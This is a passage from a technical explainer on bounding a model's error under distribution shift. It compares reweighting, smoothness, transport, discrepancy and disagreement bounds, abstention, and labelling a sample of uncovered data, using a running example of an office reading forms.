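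Finding k is the hard part. In experiments on MNIST and ImageNet, the researchers added random noise to every pixel and corrupted up to 5% of the labels. A value of k that held everywhere made the threshold far too high, so they set k = 2 by hand. This kept coverage valid for all the disturbances they tried, but it may not for others.

The researchers also used the iWildCam photographs, for which nobody knows the right r or ρ. They computed coverage for a grid of values, and the smallest sets that reached 90% coverage contained about 7 of the 182 species. They needed labelled test photographs to find those values, and could have used the same photographs to calibrate the threshold directly. They leave choosing r and ρ automatically to future work.

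#### A bound built on entropic transport

The 2025 bound of Chen and Xia covers changes in labels as well as inputs:

test error ≤ calibration error + L_h L′_ℓ · S_X + L_ℓ · S_Y.

The constant L_h limits how fast the model's output changes with the input. L_ℓ limits how fast the loss changes with the label, and L′_ℓ limits how fast it changes with the output. S_X is the average distance between matched calibration and test inputs, and S_Y is the average distance between their label distributions.

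An ordinary comparison of labels uses the same input under both distributions, which is impossible where only one of them has data. Matching solves this by comparing each test input with nearby calibration inputs. Several matchings can be equally good, and each may give a different S_Y. Chen and Xia therefore add a small relative-entropy penalty for matchings that differ from random pairing. This makes the best matching unique, so S_Y has a single value even when the supports don't overlap.

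One test of the bound used an enzyme dataset with about 9,000 mutations in 180 families. A small neural network was trained on only the largest family to predict the temperature at which a mutated enzyme changes state. On the other 179 families, its errors were mostly slightly below the estimated bounds.

In high dimensions, random samples from identical distributions can lie far apart, so the plain estimate of S_X is much too large. Splitting each sample in half and subtracting the distance between halves of the same sample corrects for this. The corrected estimate converges to the true value, but the theorem does not give the sample size at which it becomes reliable. A more basic limitation is that estimating S_Y requires labelled test data. The method can explain how much of a performance drop came from inputs and how much from labels, but a practitioner without test labels has to assume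 a value for S_Y.

### Comparing distributions through a class of models

Total variation counts every difference between P and Q, including differences that no plausible model would react to. The theorem of Shai Ben-David and co-authors, which came up in the discussion of representations, counts only differences that affect a chosen class of models. Write dis_P(h, h′) for the share of inputs from P on which the models h and h′ give different answers. Let D be the largest value of dis_Q(h, h′) − dis_P(h, h′) over all h′ in the class, and let h* be the model in the class with the smallest sum λ* of its error rates under P and Q. Then

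err_Q(h) ≤ dis_Q(h, h*) + err_Q(h*) ≤ dis_P(h, h*) + D + err_Q(h*) ≤ err_P(h) + D + λ*.

The first and last steps use the fact that two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. (The 2010 theorem takes the largest difference over all pairs of models, which gives a larger D.) D never exceeds 1, and we can estimate D, but not λ*, from unlabelled inputs.

The forms example illustrates the earlier warning about representations. If the model class can treat every kind of form separately, D can be as large as the total variation distance, 0.225. If the models ignore layout, they cannot treat web forms differently from typed ones, and D is at most 0.175. But if reading a web form correctly requires knowing its layout, a model that ignores layout and reads typed forms correctly will misread every web form, so λ* is at least 0.05, which cancels the reduction in D.

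Wang and Mao (2024), in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*, replace D with an f-divergence restricted to the class, which they call f-domain discrepancy. It never exceeds the ordinary f-divergence. For losses between 0 and 1, their KL version gives

err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + √(2 · D_KL(h)) + λ*,

where D_KL(h) is the restricted divergence. When the loss is 1 for disagreement and 0 for agreement, D_KL(h) is the two-coin KL divergence between dis_Q(h, h′) and dis_P(h, h′), maximised over h′.

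This version can be finite without overlap, but only if the class is limited enough. Suppose the class contains a model that agrees with h on all the old forms and disagrees with it on web forms. The disagreement rate is then 0 under P and 0.05 under Q, so the two-coin KL divergence is infinite. A flexible neural network could easily behave this way, so for a class of such networks the restricted KL divergence is again finite only if the support condition holds. Wang and Mao also consider a narrower class that contains only models with a low calibration error, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a model that copies h on the old forms has the same calibration error as h.

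Their experiments use the discrepancy to train models, not to certify them. On Office-Home, a set of 15,500 images in four visual styles, training with a symmetric KL version gave an average accuracy of 70.2% on the new style, compared with 68.5% for an earlier f-divergence method and 46.1% for a network without adaptation. These results suggest that the discrepancy captures useful differences between styles, but they provide little information about the size of λ*.

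### Assuming a limit on disagreement

A related method, disagreement discrepancy, avoids using λ* by making a different assumption. Elan Rosenfeld and Saurabh Garg proposed it in 2023, and Mishra and Liu built ODD on it. The method trains a second model, the critic, to agree with h on calibration inputs and disagree with it on test inputs. The estimated bound on the test error is the calibration error, plus the critic's disagreement rate on test inputs, minus its disagreement rate on calibration inputs, plus an allowance for sampling error.

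The bound holds if the true labels are no worse for h than the critic's labels. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that this is reasonable because the critic is trained to make h fail, and nobody chose the true labels for that purpose. The method also assumes that the same labelling rule applies to both datasets.

Mishra and Liu noticed that the critic's training objectives conflict where the datasets overlap. In practice, this makes the critic disagree with h too much, so the bound is too pessimistic. ODD multiplies the reward for disagreeing at each test input by a classifier's probability that the input came from the test data, which reduces the reward where calibration data are plentiful.

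On benchmarks with many kinds of shift, the researchers measured how far each predicted accuracy was from the true accuracy and how often it was a valid lower bound. The next table gives results for models trained without domain-adversarial methods, which try to make the two datasets look alike. The first three rows use the model's logits (its outputs before they are converted to probabilities) or a confidence based on them.

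| Method | Average gap between predicted and true accuracy | Valid bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original disagreement bound | 15.3 points | 99% |
| ODD | 11.9 points | 93% |
| Thresholded confidence, which gives no bound | 6.6 points | 29% |
| ODD with a richer internal representation | 25.4 points | 99% |

The allowance for sampling error was set for a 1% failure rate, so ODD's 7% failure rate suggests that its assumptions did not always hold. For models trained with domain-adversarial methods, only 73% of ODD's bounds and 75% of the original bounds were valid. These methods make the datasets look alike, which can discard information about the test data and cause ODD to overestimate the overlap.

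ODD also assumes that, within the overlap, h makes no more errors under Q than under P. This assumption compares how much the overlap contributes to the total error under each distribution, so it can fail just because a difficult kind of input becomes more common. In the forms example, if all three old kinds count as overlapping, their contribution to the error rises from 0.047 to 0.0855. A critic that may disagree only on web forms then gives a bound of 0.047 + 0.05 = 0.097, which is too low if the model misreads every web form. A fully flexible critic without the overlap rule gives 0.272, the total variation bound. ODD's gradual weights reduce this risk in practice, since a damaged form gets a weight of about 0.9 when the two samples are the same size.

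### Abstaining on data that calibration does not cover

The office could also send web forms to a clerk. The model then answers the other 95% of forms with an error rate of 0.090, and its unknown error rate on web forms no longer matters. If the sorting step catches only 90% of web forms, the rest make up 0.5% of all forms and add at most 0.005 to the share of all forms that the model misreads. For prediction sets, returning every label has the same effect as abstaining.

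When new data are harder to recognise, the method has to decide where to abstain. In 2020 Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors proved a guarantee for learning with rejection that holds for any P and Q. They assume that the true labelling rule belongs to a class of models with limited flexibility. After fitting a model, their algorithm looks for other models in the class that agree with the fitted one on the labelled calibration data but disagree with it on many test inputs. It rejects the inputs where they disagree and keeps those whose labels the calibration data determine. With enough data, few of the accepted test inputs receive wrong answers, and the algorithm rejects few inputs from P. It may reject most inputs from Q if the two distributions have little in common. If the true rule lies outside the class, all the models in the class can agree on a wrong answer.

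*KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) selects test inputs whose distribution the calibration data can reproduce. It starts with kernel mean matching, which chooses calibration weights so that the weighted averages of many smooth functions of the input match their averages on the test data. A cap on the weights limits the influence of any one calibration example. The selective version also gives each test input a weight between 0 and 1 and requires these weights to average at least τ. Solving for both sets of weights together tends to push the weights of poorly covered test inputs towards zero. The method keeps the test inputs with large weights, repeats the matching for them alone, and then runs weighted conformal prediction.

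The experiments involved predicting properties of molecules, such as toxicity. Each test set contained the 15% of molecules furthest from the centre of its dataset, and the selective version kept half of these molecules. The table shows the average distance between actual and nominal coverage in percentage points, for nominal levels from 50% to 90%.

| Dataset | Ordinary conformal | Matching | Selective matching |
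|---|---|---|---|
| Tox21 (toxicity) | 40.9 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| HIV (blocking the virus) | 18.5 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| AMES (mutations) | 16.6 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| hERG (heart toxicity) | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| BBB-Martins (entry into the brain) | 42.4 | 31.9 | 21.3 |

The selective figures describe only the molecules the method kept, so some of the improvement may come from leaving out the difficult ones. On BBB-Martins, coverage was still off by 21 points. The user chooses in advance what share of inputs to keep, and the method keeps that share whether or not calibration data cover them. If 70% of test inputs were uncovered, a rule that keeps half of all inputs would have to include some uncovered ones.

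Laghuvarapu and colleagues prove a bound on the coverage error for the matched inputs. The first term grows with the remaining mismatch, and the second is about 6.2/√n_eff at 95% confidence, where n_eff is the effective sample size. The second term alone is 20 percentage points when n_eff is 1,000, and n_eff must be about 15,500 to reduce it to 5 points. The bound shows why good matching and even weights both matter, but it is too loose to certify coverage at the sample sizes most users have.

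### Labelling a sample of the uncovered data

If the office can recognise web forms, transcribing a few of them may settle the question at little cost. Suppose it picks m web forms at random and measures the model's average loss on them. By Hoeffding's inequality, this average is within M√(log(2/δ)/(2m)) of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. Web forms are only a share ε of the test data, so any error in their average loss affects the total by only ε times as much. To determine their contribution to the test loss to within g, the office needs

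m ≥ ε²M² log(2/δ) / (2g²).

For ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, the office can estimate web forms' contribution to the error rate to within one percentage point by labeling 47 of them, or to within half a point by labeling 185. By the same inequality, estimating the whole test error to within one point from a random sample of test forms would take about 18,400 labels. Labeling only web forms reduces the number of labels by a factor of 1/ε², or 400, because the office labels no forms of the kinds that reweighting already covers. If the model reads all 47 web forms correctly, the error rate on web forms is below 6.2% with 95% confidence, and the upper end of the split bound falls from 0.1355 to 0.0886.

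The estimate for the covered part also has sampling error. With 1,000 calibration forms, the standard error of the reweighted average is 0.020, so once the office has labelled a few dozen web forms, it gains more by labelling extra damaged forms. It can also add the labelled web forms to the calibration set, where they would make up about 4.5% of the enlarged set and have a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. The support condition would then hold for the current test mix.

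The sample has to represent the new data. If all 47 forms came from one client, they would be weak evidence about other clients. The result would also stop applying if the office redesigned the web form. Labels may arrive late, for example when the loss depends on whether a patient recovers. Until they arrive, the office needs one of the other remedies.

### Are smoothness and distance easier to justify than support?

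One objection is that these remedies replace one untestable assumption with another. Nobody can verify a slope limit L in a region without labels, and the choice of distance is disputable. The experiments support this objection, since Aolaritei and colleagues set k by hand and estimating Chen and Xia's S_Y term requires test labels.

The support condition is either true or false, and if it is false, reweighting gives a wrong answer with no indication of how wrong it is. With a slope limit L, we can calculate how the bound changes as we weaken the assumption, which is how Khan and colleagues recommend using L. Suppose the office can tolerate a test error of 10%. The smoothness table shows that the error stays within 10% for any L up to 0.27, which is 2.7 times the steepest slope among the old kinds. The office can then ask people who know the forms whether moving from scanned to digital text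 could change the error rate that sharply. Even if they choose too small an L, the true error cannot exceed the split bound.

In some settings, L or r also has a physical basis. An engineer may know how much noise a sensor adds, which translates into a distance much more directly than into a chi-squared radius.

The reply justifies using smoothness in a sensitivity analysis, but not certifying a system with a single value of L, because the calibration data are equally consistent with every larger value. If a wrong answer would have serious consequences and labels are available, a few dozen of them are more useful than an argument about L.

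### Choosing a remedy

The office could combine these remedies, for example by labeling some web forms now, sending the rest to a clerk until the results arrive, and using the split bound for any kind that appears later.

| What the practitioner knows or can do | Remedy | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the share of uncovered data and the largest possible loss | Split bound | The share or the largest loss is higher than assumed |
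| Knows which old inputs the new ones resemble, and the ratio on the covered part | Smoothness bound | Performance changes abruptly, or the distance ignores what matters to the model |
| Knows how far outcomes can move, for example from sensor noise | Wasserstein or Lévy–Prokhorov ball | The loss or score is more sensitive than assumed |
| Has reason to think one model in a limited class could do well on both datasets | Class-restricted discrepancy | The joint error is large, and unlabelled data do not show it |
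| Has unlabelled test inputs and believes the true labels are less hostile than a trained critic | Disagreement bound or ODD | The critic is too weak, or the method overestimates the overlap |
| Can hand some cases to a person | Abstention | The method keeps uncovered inputs, or rejects too many to be useful |
| Can recognise new data and label some of them | Labelled sample of the uncovered part | The sample is unrepresentative, or the new data change again |
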